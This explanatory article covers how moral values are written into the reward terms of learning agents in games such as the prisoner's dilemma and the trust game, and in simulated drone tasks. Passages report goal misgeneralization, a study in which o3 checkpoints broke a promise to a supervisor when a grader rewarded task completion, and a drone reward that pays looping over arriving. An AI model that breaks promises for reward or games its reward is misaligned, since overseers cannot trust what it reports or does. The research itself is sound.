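# Moral values as reward terms: how ethical objectives are added to the payoffs of machine agents in games, and what goes wrong

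## Rewards, games and what a moral term is

Machine ethics is the study of how artificial systems can behave acceptably towards people and other machines. One popular method is to express a moral value as a number, such as a bonus for helping another player or a penalty for stealing, and add it to whatever the system already maximises. Researchers mostly use this method in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high numerical rewards. The setting is often a game in the economist's sense, a situation in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose.

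Philosophers brought games into ethics well before anyone trained a machine on them. In a 1954 lecture, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Richard Braithwaite used John Nash's work on bargaining to defend one solution to a problem of fair division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory to an ethical problem. David Gauthier later based a whole moral theory on game theory. In *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* (1992), Gauthier's former doctoral student Peter Danielson applied the idea in software, having small programs with different principles play against one another. Danielson wrote the principles into the programs, whereas in reinforcement learning the designer writes the reward and the program learns how to act.

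### How an agent compares actions

An agent, here, is a program that chooses actions in an environment. At each step it observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard objective: the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

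$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The sum is the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts for 10 now, for 9 one step later and for about 3.5 after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0, only the next reward counts.

Such an agent chooses by estimating the return from each available action and favouring the action with the highest estimate. It does not separately consider whether that action is morally acceptable. Moral considerations can therefore affect its choice only if they change these estimates or if the designer removes some of the available actions.

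Other agents complicate the estimate, because the reward for an action then depends on what they do. A payoff matrix sets this out for two players. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
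|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $3p$ for cooperating and $4p + (1-p) = 3p + 1$ for defecting. Defecting has an expected payoff one point higher for every value of $p$, so the agent doesn't need to predict what its opponent will do. The same is true for the opponent, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates, is a social dilemma.

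Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. For learning agents, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. This definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for any of the agents.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the same structure in 1977 with an example of two soldiers at their mortars, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. If both stay, they halt the enemy but will almost surely be injured. If both flee, the enemy captures them. If only one stays, he dies and the other escapes. Each does better by fleeing whatever the other does, so a promise to stay is worth little. The soldiers need some way to chain themselves to their mortars, and Ullmann-Margalit argued that moral norms serve this purpose. Adding a moral term to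 a reward function is an attempt to do the same for machine agents by changing their payoffs.

Agents can also cooperate without a moral term, simply to maximize their own return. Suppose the game repeats without end against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the agent's previous move. Steady cooperation has a return of $3/(1-\gamma)$. Steady defection gives 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a return of $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Cooperation has the higher return when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3, so a patient agent has reason to cooperate even without a moral term. Cooperation in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that a moral term had any effect.

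### The form of a moral term

Most proposals fit one pattern:

total reward = task reward + *w* × moral term

The task reward is for doing the job or scoring in the game, and *w* is the moral weight. With a weight of 0, the agent is an ordinary one. Some designers train on the moral term alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs reward design with mechanism design, which means setting a game's rules so that players who pursue their own payoffs arrive at the result the designer wants. The pairing fits moral terms well because they change what the agent counts as reward without changing how it deliberates.

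Designers have turned several moral theories into reward terms. An outcome term depends only on what the players get. For example, the utilitarian reward in Tennant and colleagues' experiments is the agent's own payoff plus its opponent's. An act term depends on what the agent did, regardless of the result. The deontological reward in the same experiments is a fixed penalty when the agent defects against a player who cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise. A distribution term depends on how evenly the payoffs are divided. Ghasemi and Crowley mention the max–min criterion, which ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off player. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which agents lose reward when they earn less than the average, which gives a group a motive to punish anyone who gets ahead by acting selfishly.

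The choice of moral term matters even in a game with four outcomes. Mutual defection gives both players the same payoff, so a term that measures only inequality does not penalize it. The deontological penalty is also 0 if both players defected in the previous round. Only the sum of payoffs ranks mutual defection as the worst of the four outcomes, with 2 points against 4 or 6 for the others. But the sum also rates an outcome where one player gets 4 and the other gets 0 as twice as good as one where each gets 1.

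### A weight that works until the stakes change

The simplest outcome term is the other player's payoff, multiplied by a weight *w* and added to the agent's own payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*. In both cases, cooperating is worth more only if *w* is above 1/3, and mutual cooperation then becomes the only equilibrium.

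Whatever the other player does, an agent that switches from defection to cooperation loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. The weight *w* must therefore exceed the agent's loss divided by the other player's gain, which is 1/3. Hamilton's rule in biology is the same inequality, with the relatedness of two animals in place of *w*. *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions* shows how enough relatedness turns a prisoner's dilemma into a "Harmony Game", in which mutual cooperation is stable.

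A designer might now choose *w* = 0.5, well above the threshold, and see the agents cooperate in every test. Then the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, rises from 4 to 5 while everything else stays the same.

| Agent's move / other's move | Temptation 4, any *w* | Temptation 4, *w* = 0.5 | Temptation 5, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 4.5 | 4.5 |
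| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Cooperate / defect | 4*w* | 2 | 2.5 |
| Defect / defect | 1 + *w* | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the last column, defecting is the best reply to a cooperator (5 against 4.5) and cooperating is the best reply to a defector (2.5 against 1.5), so neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable. In the two stable outcomes, one agent defects and gets a game payoff of 5, while the other cooperates and gets 0. The exploited agent keeps cooperating because the moral term counts its partner's gain at half the value of its own. Without that term, both agents would defect. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise and cooperate two times in three, but one still exploits the other in four rounds out of nine.

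Apt and Schäfer (2011) give the general theory in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add a fraction of the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest fraction at which some outcome with the highest total becomes an equilibrium. Converted to a weight on the other player's payoff, their formula gives 1/3 for the original matrix and 2/3 for the one with a temptation of 5. They also prove that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the required fraction unchanged. The weight of 0.5 failed because one payoff changed relative to the rest. An act term, unlike this weight, can fail when all the payoffs are scaled up. For example, a fixed penalty of 1.5 for defecting outweighs a gain of 1 point, but not the gain of 10 points that results from multiplying every payoff by ten.

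Setting the weight high does not always secure cooperation. A larger fraction never undoes the result in Apt and Schäfer's framework, and *w* = 1 restores cooperation at a temptation of 5. But at a temptation of 7, exploitation yields a total of 7 points, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. An agent that values the other's payoff as much as its own will then defect against a cooperator, which is correct by the measure its designer chose. Preventing this requires an act term or a distribution term. For some games, including the tragedy of the commons as Apt and Schäfer model it, no finite fraction is enough. In other environments, researchers can compute a weight in advance and prove that it suffices.

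Willis and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that a moral term adds reward from outside the game. A designer who controls every agent can impose it, but a self-interested party has no reason to adopt it. They propose instead a contract in which players give one another shares of the payoffs they actually receive, and they calculate the largest share each can keep while cooperation remains the best choice. When both players exchange equal shares in the matrix above, each can keep up to three quarters of its own payoff. If the temptation payoff is 5, the limit falls to three fifths.

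### Reward and learned goal

This arithmetic assumes that the agent maximises the reward as written. But during training, reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, and the trained system may end up pursuing something else that happened to correlate with reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives clear examples of agents learning the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right. The reward function contained no mistake, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. Placing the coin at random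 in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, because going right then sometimes failed to reach the coin. The same problem can arise with moral terms. If the neighbour in need always stands by the door during training, a reward for helping may produce an agent that has learned to go to the door rather than to help.

A trained system can also make reward itself its goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* distinguishes this from merely earning a lot of reward. Its "reward optimizer" would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a given system is like that. They took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from a training run that included no safety training. They then trained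 some copies on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and other copies on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding job in which it could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it and complete the task.

The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it rewarded honesty. An earlier checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so sensitivity to the grader had grown over the run. These were not released models, and the exact rates matter less than the gap. As long as honesty is rewarded, a model that keeps promises regardless of reward will earn the same score as one that keeps them only for the reward. A designer therefore can't tell from a high moral reward in training which of the two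 models they have.

### The case for writing the value down

Tennant and colleagues argue for explicit moral terms by contrasting them with the usual way of training language models, in which people rank the model's outputs and a second model infers a reward from the rankings. Collecting the rankings is expensive, the raters may not be representative, and the resulting values are never written down in a form that a person can check. People can read, audit and change a written term. Anyone who sees *w* = 0.5 in the formula can work out, as above, that it will fail at a temptation of 5, and can replace it. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must specify the reward for each environment, whereas human rankings can cover anything that people can put into words.

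Adding the written term to the task reward gives up part of this advantage. Moral considerations have no common unit, so a composite reward depends on the scales its designer happened to choose, as Ghasemi and Crowley point out. It also hides the trade-offs inside one total. They prefer to keep the objectives separate and examine the Pareto set, which contains the policies for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They concede that this doesn't settle which of those policies to deploy. Scalarisation, which turns several rewards into one number that an agent can maximise, is one way to choose among them, and the choice depends on the weight given to the moral term.

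Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a single reward number can represent only one respect in which an action is good or bad, while ordinary choices have several. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is pleasant but unhealthy. They also object to mixing moral and non-moral rewards. In an experiment by Noothigattu and colleagues, an agent learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, partly from rewards inferred from demonstrations in which the player spared them. Those inferred rewards combined game points with penalties meant to be moral, and Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral. That seems harsh, since the agent did what its designers hoped, but their objection is still a good reason to define the moral term as a separate function that a designer can inspect and measure,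 even if training later adds it to the task reward.

Researchers most often build ethics into a learning agent by changing its reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and narrowed 605 results to a few dozen relevant papers (they give the final count as 62 in one place and 48 in another). They list 22 papers that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy, the next most common choice. They found three patterns among the papers that write ethics into a reward or objective. Many papers treat ethics as one more objective beside profit or efficiency, either combined with the others in a weighted sum or kept separate. Others treat it as a constraint, so that good behaviour adds no reward and bad behaviour is forbidden or penalised. A strict ban on defecting against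 cooperators would hold however high the temptation payoff rose, but it would allow no exceptions. The rest equate ethical behaviour with the benefit of a group of agents, typically in games about sharing food or water.

Vishwanath and colleagues also found that most of the algorithms came with no statement of who had decided what counts as right. Research teams seldom shared test environments, and they usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with one whose ethics were specified differently.

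## The trust game: whether betrayal can be written into payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, so neither can respond to the other's move. In many real dealings, one side has to go first and rely on the other. The economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe designed the trust game in 1995 to measure this reliance. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) use it in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* to argue that adding moral values to a game's final payoffs is not always enough.

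In their version, player 1 starts with $100 and may give any part of it to the experimenter, who triples that amount and passes it to player 2. Player 2 may then send any part of his money back to her. If she gives up $50, he receives $150, and if he sends back $75, she ends with $125 and he ends with $75. In general, if she gives up $x$ dollars and he sends back $y$, she ends with $100 - x + y$ and he ends with $3x - y$. Each dollar she gives up adds two dollars to the total, which reaches $300 if she gives up everything.

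Backward induction solves such a game from the last move to the first. Each dollar player 2 sends back makes him a dollar poorer, and player 1 has no later move to reward or punish him. If he cares only about money, he sends back nothing. Player 1 can foresee this, so she keeps her $100 and he gets $0. Hobbes described the same problem in 1651 through a character called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant once the other side has kept it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

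People generally give money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think many people feel it is wrong to give nothing back to someone who has trusted them. They doubt that poor reasoning is the main explanation, since the game is so simple. Language models also depart from the selfish solution. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT4, playing 53 personas, sent a median of 70% of its money in a one-shot game.

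### Why a weight on the other player's money fails

Suppose a designer gives both players the simplest moral term from the previous section, the other's payoff multiplied by 0.5. Each dollar that player 1 gives up brings player 2 three dollars, which she counts as $1.50, so she gives up all $100 even if she expects nothing back. Player 2 now has $300. Each dollar he sends back costs him a dollar, but he counts her gain as only 50 cents, so he keeps everything. The same weight that secured cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma therefore leaves player 1 with nothing. Player 2 will send money back only if the weight exceeds 1, and then he sends back all $300. The utilitarian reward leaves him indifferent, because moving money between the players doesn't change the total.

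A strong enough dislike of inequality would make him split the $300, but he would also split it if the experimenter had handed him the money. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, turn this observation into a test. In their trust game, player 1 can hold, which gives both players 0, or send. If she sends, player 2 either keeps the money, which gives her −1 and him 3, or returns it, which gives each of them 1. In a companion game, player 2 faces the same final choice, but player 1 has done nothing beforehand.

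A person might well return the money in the first game and keep it in the second. In experiments, McCabe and colleagues found that people act more generously after someone has trusted them. A payoff that depends only on how much each player ends up with cannot produce this difference, because the two possible splits are the same in both games.

Conitzer and colleagues call the missing consideration betrayal. Player 1 knowingly enables player 2 to choose between benefiting them both and benefiting himself even more while seriously hurting her, and he chooses the second. His obligation to her depends on what she gave up and what she could have had. A designer can add altruism to the final payoffs and then solve the game. Conitzer and colleagues argue that the designer can't adjust the payoffs first for betrayal, because working out whether player 2 ought to care about player 1's payoff is part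 of solving the game.

### Solving the game more than once

*An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008) proposes a solution concept that changes the players' preferences. A solution concept is a rule for deciding how players will play a game, and Nash equilibrium is the best-known one. The method first solves the game for selfish players, then changes their preferences based on the solution. Player 2 now wants player 1 to end with at least what she could have received in that solution, unless this would leave player 2 with less than he would have received in it. The method then solves the game again with the new preferences, and repeats.

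Conitzer and colleagues draw a simplified trust game in which player 1 gives up multiples of $50 and player 2 sends back multiples of $100. The rule then leads to the following results, with player 1's money first:

| Round | Player 2 makes sure she has | If she gives up $50 | If she gives up $100 | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no minimum | 50, 150 | 0, 300 | give nothing: 100, 0 |
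| 2 | at least $100 | 150, 50 | 100, 200 | give $50: 150, 50 |
| 3 | at least $150 | 150, 50 | 200, 100 | give $100: 200, 100 |

Adding a fourth round doesn't change the result. Both players end up better off than in the selfish solution, but player 1's gain comes from the restriction to multiples of $100. When she gives up $50 in round 2, the smallest repayment player 2 can make is $100, twice what she gave up. If he can send back any amount, he sends back only the $50, and she ends with $100 whatever she does. She then loses nothing by trusting him, but he gets the whole gain.

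The method also passes Isoni and Sugden's test. In their trust game the selfish solution gives player 1 a payoff of 0, so player 2 must not leave her with −1, and he returns the money. In the companion game the selfish solution already gives her −1, so he has no reason to do more.

Some other models that take the first player's conduct into account fail this test. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of fairness, players gain utility from being kind to those who are kind to them. But if player 1 is certain that player 2 will return the money, she is choosing between a payoff of 0 for each player and a payoff of 1 for each. Sending is better for both, so it isn't kind by the model's definition. Player 2 then has no kindness to repay and keeps the money. Isoni and Sugden compare him to a worker who receives more than the minimum wage and reasons that the employer was only buying extra effort. They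 suggest a different motive, doing one's part in a mutually beneficial practice as long as others do theirs. A moral term based on the history of play can therefore still miss betrayal if it rewards only the repayment of kindness, because player 1 can trust player 2 without being kind to him.

Letchford and colleagues defined their concept only for two-player games with perfect information, where each player can see the full state, as in chess. Extending it would require deciding, for example, what player 2 owes if he can't see how much player 1 gave up.

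In *Limited-trust equilibria*, Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021) offer an equilibrium concept for any finite number of players moving at once. Each player maximises the total payoff, but gives up no more than a fixed amount compared with their most selfish reply. They prefer this limit to a weight because a player whose weight makes them give up €1 so that another gains €2 must also give up €100 so that another gains €200. In their simulations of two-player games, players with the same modest limit each earned more than under Nash play, on average by about the amount of the limit per game. But their concept doesn't capture betrayal either, because money sent back in the trust game leaves the total unchanged, so player 2 has no reason to send any.

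### Doing harm and allowing it

A game tree can also leave out what kind of act a player performs. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, a runaway train will kill player 2 unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill player 3. Many people, including many philosophers, think it would be wrong to divert the train, even though one innocent person dies either way. The words on the tree's branches, such as "do nothing" and "switch", are not formally part of the game, so no method that uses the tree alone can distinguish the two choices.

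One proposal is to label one action at every decision point as "passive". A designer could then penalize harm that follows from any other action. This solves the formal problem, but someone must still decide which action is passive. For a self-driving car on a bend, it might be following the road or holding the wheel still. The game tree may also need a further addition to represent what people deserve, for example if one of them committed a crime before the game began.

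### Putting the past into the outcome

A defender of moral terms can reply that a payoff can depend on history. In a game tree, only one path leads to each end point, so the payoff there can reflect everything that happened on the way. For example, the designer could subtract $2 from player 2's payoff for every dollar by which his repayment falls short of what player 1 gave up. Until he has repaid that amount, each dollar he sends back costs him $1 and saves him $2, so he repays exactly what she gave up.

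*Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI* (2017) adds a "Kantian value" for each player to the payoffs of a trust game. This value is meant to come from human experiments. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) adds a second game, the "conscience game", which treats an equal division of the gain as fair. If player 1 gives up $50 and player 2 receives $150, the gain is $100, so player 2 should send back $100, which is the original $50 plus half the gain.

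Moral philosophers call the general strategy consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines act-consequentialism as the view that an act is right because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) gives a recipe for turning other theories into this form, which is to rank outcomes by whatever is relevant to an act's rightness under those theories. The recipe works only with a broad notion of outcome. In Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, an outcome includes everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. "She has $0 because he kept what she entrusted to him" is then a different and worse outcome than "she has $0 because she never had any money".

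Portmore argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory. Paul Hurley argues that it fails even for standard ones such as Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics, in some cases because the ranking leaves out features that those theories use to judge actions. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* holds that the more important question is whether anyone should consequentialise a theory even if they can.

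Portmore's recipe has a practical gap for designers because it starts from the verdicts of a theory that somebody already holds. The $2 penalty works because the designer has decided that player 2 owes player 1 what she gave up. Suppose new rules force her to give up all $100. She hasn't trusted anyone, but player 2 still incurs the penalty for betrayal if he keeps the money. Solving the new game with Letchford and colleagues' method would show that he owes her nothing. A designer can therefore write betrayal into the payoffs of one game at a time, but a formula for all games is much harder to write because it must include what player 1 could have had, which a record of the moves doesn't contain.

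### What a reward on the current state cannot express

Reinforcement learning adds a further restriction, because it usually uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. If the state shows only that player 2 has $300 and player 1 has nothing, the agent cannot distinguish money entrusted to it from a windfall. The designer can add the money's source to the state, but other moral requirements cause difficulties even when the state includes everything relevant to a single choice.

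In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. No reward based on its position makes these four policies better than all the others.

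A moral requirement can have the same structure. Suppose an agent meets two people with equal claims, one after the other, and may help both or neither but must not help only one. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for helping the first and second person, each relative to refusing.

| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Help both | $a + b$ | yes |
| Help neither | 0 | yes |
| Help only the first | $a$ | no |
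| Help only the second | $b$ | no |

Both $a$ and $b$ must be negative for helping neither to beat helping only one. But then $a + b$ is lower than either of them, so helping both becomes the worst policy, whatever moral weight the designer chooses.

Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and Markov rewards could not express some of these sets. The share these rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. But they prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent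 will operate may therefore be unable to write one reward for it, much as with the betrayal penalty.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes clear that these limits apply to a fixed description of the state. If the state records whether the agent helped the first person, the reward for helping the second can depend on that, which removes the problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which track past events and change the reward accordingly, can express an either-or requirement that Markov rewards cannot.

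Recording the whole history of a game is seldom practical, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with each round. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have 4<sup>10</sup> possible histories, more than a million. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards based on the whole history partly for this reason. Designers usually record only a small part of the past, such as the opponent's last move, and an agent can't respond to a betrayal that isn't recorded.

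### Choosing a moral principle along with the move

In the models described so far, the players' values come from a designer or a fixed procedure. In *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025) object that such players have no moral agency, since they never decide whether to be moral. In their framework, a player chooses a moral principle and an action together, and the principle determines how the player values the result.

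Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can choose selfishness, which counts only the player's own payoff, or empathy, which counts only the other's. This gives each player four options. A player who chooses empathy always does better by cooperating, and one who chooses selfishness always does better by defecting, so only two options remain. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one defects), the players value the results as follows:

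| | Other: empathy, cooperate | Other: selfishness, defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Empathy, cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Selfishness, defect** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |

In two of the equilibria, one player cooperates out of empathy and the other selfishly defects. The cooperator gets 0 points from the game but values the result at 4, because empathy counts only the defector's points. In the third, which Gouri Suresh and Studtmann find more interesting, both players randomise. If *T* is the temptation payoff, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff for mutual defection, each cooperates with probability

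$$\frac{T-P}{(T-P)+(T-R)}$$

which is 3/4 here. The players then average 2.5 points each, compared with 1 when both are always selfish. If the temptation rises to 5, the probability falls to 2/3, but it never falls to 1/2 however large the temptation becomes.

These predictions follow human behaviour fairly closely. Predicted and observed cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.98 across four games tested by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, and 0.84 across seven games from Rapoport and Chammah's 1965 study. Both sets are small, and rates can be highly correlated without being equal. The experiments typically used anonymous players, whereas the model assumes two people who know and care about each other.

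The exploited player's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, which is odd for a model of empathy. Lowering that payoff from 0 to −100 would leave the cooperation rate at 3/4. The selfish player ignores the victim's loss, and the empathetic victim counts only the exploiter's gain.

Gouri Suresh and Studtmann emphasise that the model has no adjustable parameters but acknowledge that it needs a common scale for the two principles. The result depends heavily on that scale. Halving every empathy payoff lowers the cooperation rate from 3/4 to 2/7, while raising them all by a third instead makes both players always cooperate. The scale therefore functions much like the moral weight in an ordinary reward.

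Choosing between these two principles would not prevent betrayal in the trust game, either. Both depend only on the final amounts of money, so player 2 would have no more reason to repay someone who trusted him than to share a windfall. The framework allows principles that depend on what the other player did or which principle that player chose, but a modeller has to specify them and put them on the same scale as selfishness.

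## Rescue and wildlife drones: setting moral numbers by hand

Programmers usually choose the numbers in a moral term by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, tested how much those choices matter. They simulated drones that bring disaster aid, cross a game reserve or deliver a defibrillator, and compared hand-set rewards with rewards computed from formulas that specialists in each field already use. No other player responds to the drones, so any failure comes from the numbers or the learning.

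They cite two findings on how unreliable it is to set rewards by hand. Knox and colleagues found that published reward functions for self-driving cars penalise a collision by between 10 and 1,000 points. This range may exaggerate the disagreement, because a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the other rewards, and multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. Booth and colleagues provide more direct evidence: in their study, experts needed about four attempts on average to design an effective reward for a simple 4×4 grid.

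A rating scale can also restrict the judgments people express. For the dataset *Hand-set reward function values* (2024), Rigley and colleagues asked 13 PhD-level computer scientists and engineers to score a drone for delaying life-saving medicine and for scaring away wildlife. The scale had 11 points from −50 to +50. If the points are evenly spaced, the mildest penalty is 10 and the harshest is 50, so nobody could rate one penalised harm as more than five times as bad as another.

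### Five guesses against one model

Each drone task in the 2025 experiments takes place on a 20×20 grid with a start and a goal. Rigley and colleagues made five maps per task. On each map they trained agents with five hand-set rewards and one modelled reward, for 90 experiments in all. A single programmer chose the hand-set values and revised them after seeing the results.

| Task | What the hand-set reward counts | Values tried | Best version |
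|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | entering one of five needy "hotspots"; finishing; −1 for any other step | hotspot 10, 50 or 100; finish 0, 50 or 100 | hotspot 10, finish 100 |
| Game reserve | scaring wildlife; finishing; any other step | scaring −10 or −50; finish 10, 50 or 100; other 0 or −1 | scaring −50, finish 10 |
| Defibrillator | delay; finishing | −1 or −10 per 10 or 20 seconds; finish 0 or 50; or −1 per square | −1 per square |

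In the game reserve, the best policy depends on the penalty, reward and discount factor together. One version had a penalty of 10 for scaring animals, a reward of 100 for finishing and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the direct route takes ten steps and scares a herd on the fifth, while a detour takes twelve steps and scares nothing. The direct route is worth about 38.7 − 6.6 = 32.2 and the detour about 31.4, so the best policy is to take the direct route even though it scares the herd. With a penalty of 50 and a reward of 10, the detour is much better.

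The modelled rewards pay 50 for reaching the goal. For every other step, a formula μ computes the reward from the square that the drone enters. In the disaster task the formula comes from Song and Park, who fitted three equations to data on natural disasters. With *G* for a square's economic output (GDP), *A* for its area and *P* for its population, the equations are approximately:

- lives lost = 976 − 0.439*G* + 0.0004*A* + 0.0702*P*
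- lives affected = 205,645 − 96.7*G* + 0.0954*A* + 18.0*P*
- damage costs = 17,968 + 477*G* + 0.0425*A* + 0.244*P*

Rigley and colleagues multiply the three predictions and subtract the highest product on the map.

For the game reserve they use the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right) - axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \beta xy - Dy$$

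Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *K* is the population the environment can support, *a* and *β* describe the effects of predation, and *D* is the predators' death rate. The programmer runs the model with and without the drone's disturbance, and the reward is the negative of the difference between the two results.

The defibrillator reward uses a published estimate of the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$, where $t$ is the time to defibrillation in minutes. The estimated chance falls from 55% at one minute to 37% at two and 14% at ten. The programmer again subtracts the highest value on the map.

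In the disaster task, the drone with the modelled reward relieved more predicted damage in total than the hand-set drones did on average on four of the five maps, and more per square on three, though some hand-set versions beat it. In the game reserve, the modelled drone disturbed no wildlife on any map, while the hand-set drones often did, and the difference was statistically significant. In the defibrillator task, the modelled drone beat the hand-set average but only equalled the best hand-set version, because any fixed penalty per square makes the shortest route best and the more detailed survival curve does not improve the route.

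The results support Rigley and colleagues' conclusion that modelled rewards are more consistent. The claim that these rewards perform better is weaker, because the averages include early attempts that a programmer would normally discard after tuning, and the measures of success came largely from the same models as the rewards. For example, the disaster agents trained on predicted damage were also assessed on predicted damage, which favours the modelled reward.

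### Moral choices inside the models

When a scientific formula replaces a programmer's guess, the moral choices remain but are harder to see. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still choose the model, set the reward for finishing and decide how to compare the disturbed ecosystem with the undisturbed one. They say their method doesn't replace moral philosophy, and that domain models should supply only the translation into numbers.

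The disaster formula shows how much that translation can affect the drone's choices. Rigley and colleagues multiply deaths, people affected and damage costs because they assume the three are equally important. But the product gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, so a 10% rise in property damage counts the same as a 10% rise in deaths. Starting from the constant terms in the equations, one more unit of GDP lowers predicted deaths and the predicted number of people affected by about 0.05% each, and raises predicted costs by about 2.7%. The drone will therefore favour the richer of two otherwise similar squares even though the equations predict fewer deaths there, which few utilitarians would accept as a rule for emergency aid.

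The wildlife formula treats the undisturbed ecosystem as ideal and penalises every departure from it. A change that helped an endangered species would count against the drone just as much as one that harmed it. The survival formula ignores time already spent, because its $t$ is only the time still needed to reach the patient from a given square. A drone that has wandered for ten minutes gets the same reward for entering that square as one that flew straight there, although the patient's chances are much worse. As in the trust game, the state omits morally relevant history.

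### A drone that never arrives

The best hand-set disaster reward also has a more basic flaw. It pays 10 for entering a hotspot, −1 for any other ordinary step and 100 for finishing, with a discount factor of 0.96. A drone next to a hotspot could enter, leave and enter again for ever. The return is

$$\frac{10 - 0.96 \times 1}{1 - 0.96^2} = \frac{9.04}{0.0784} \approx 115$$

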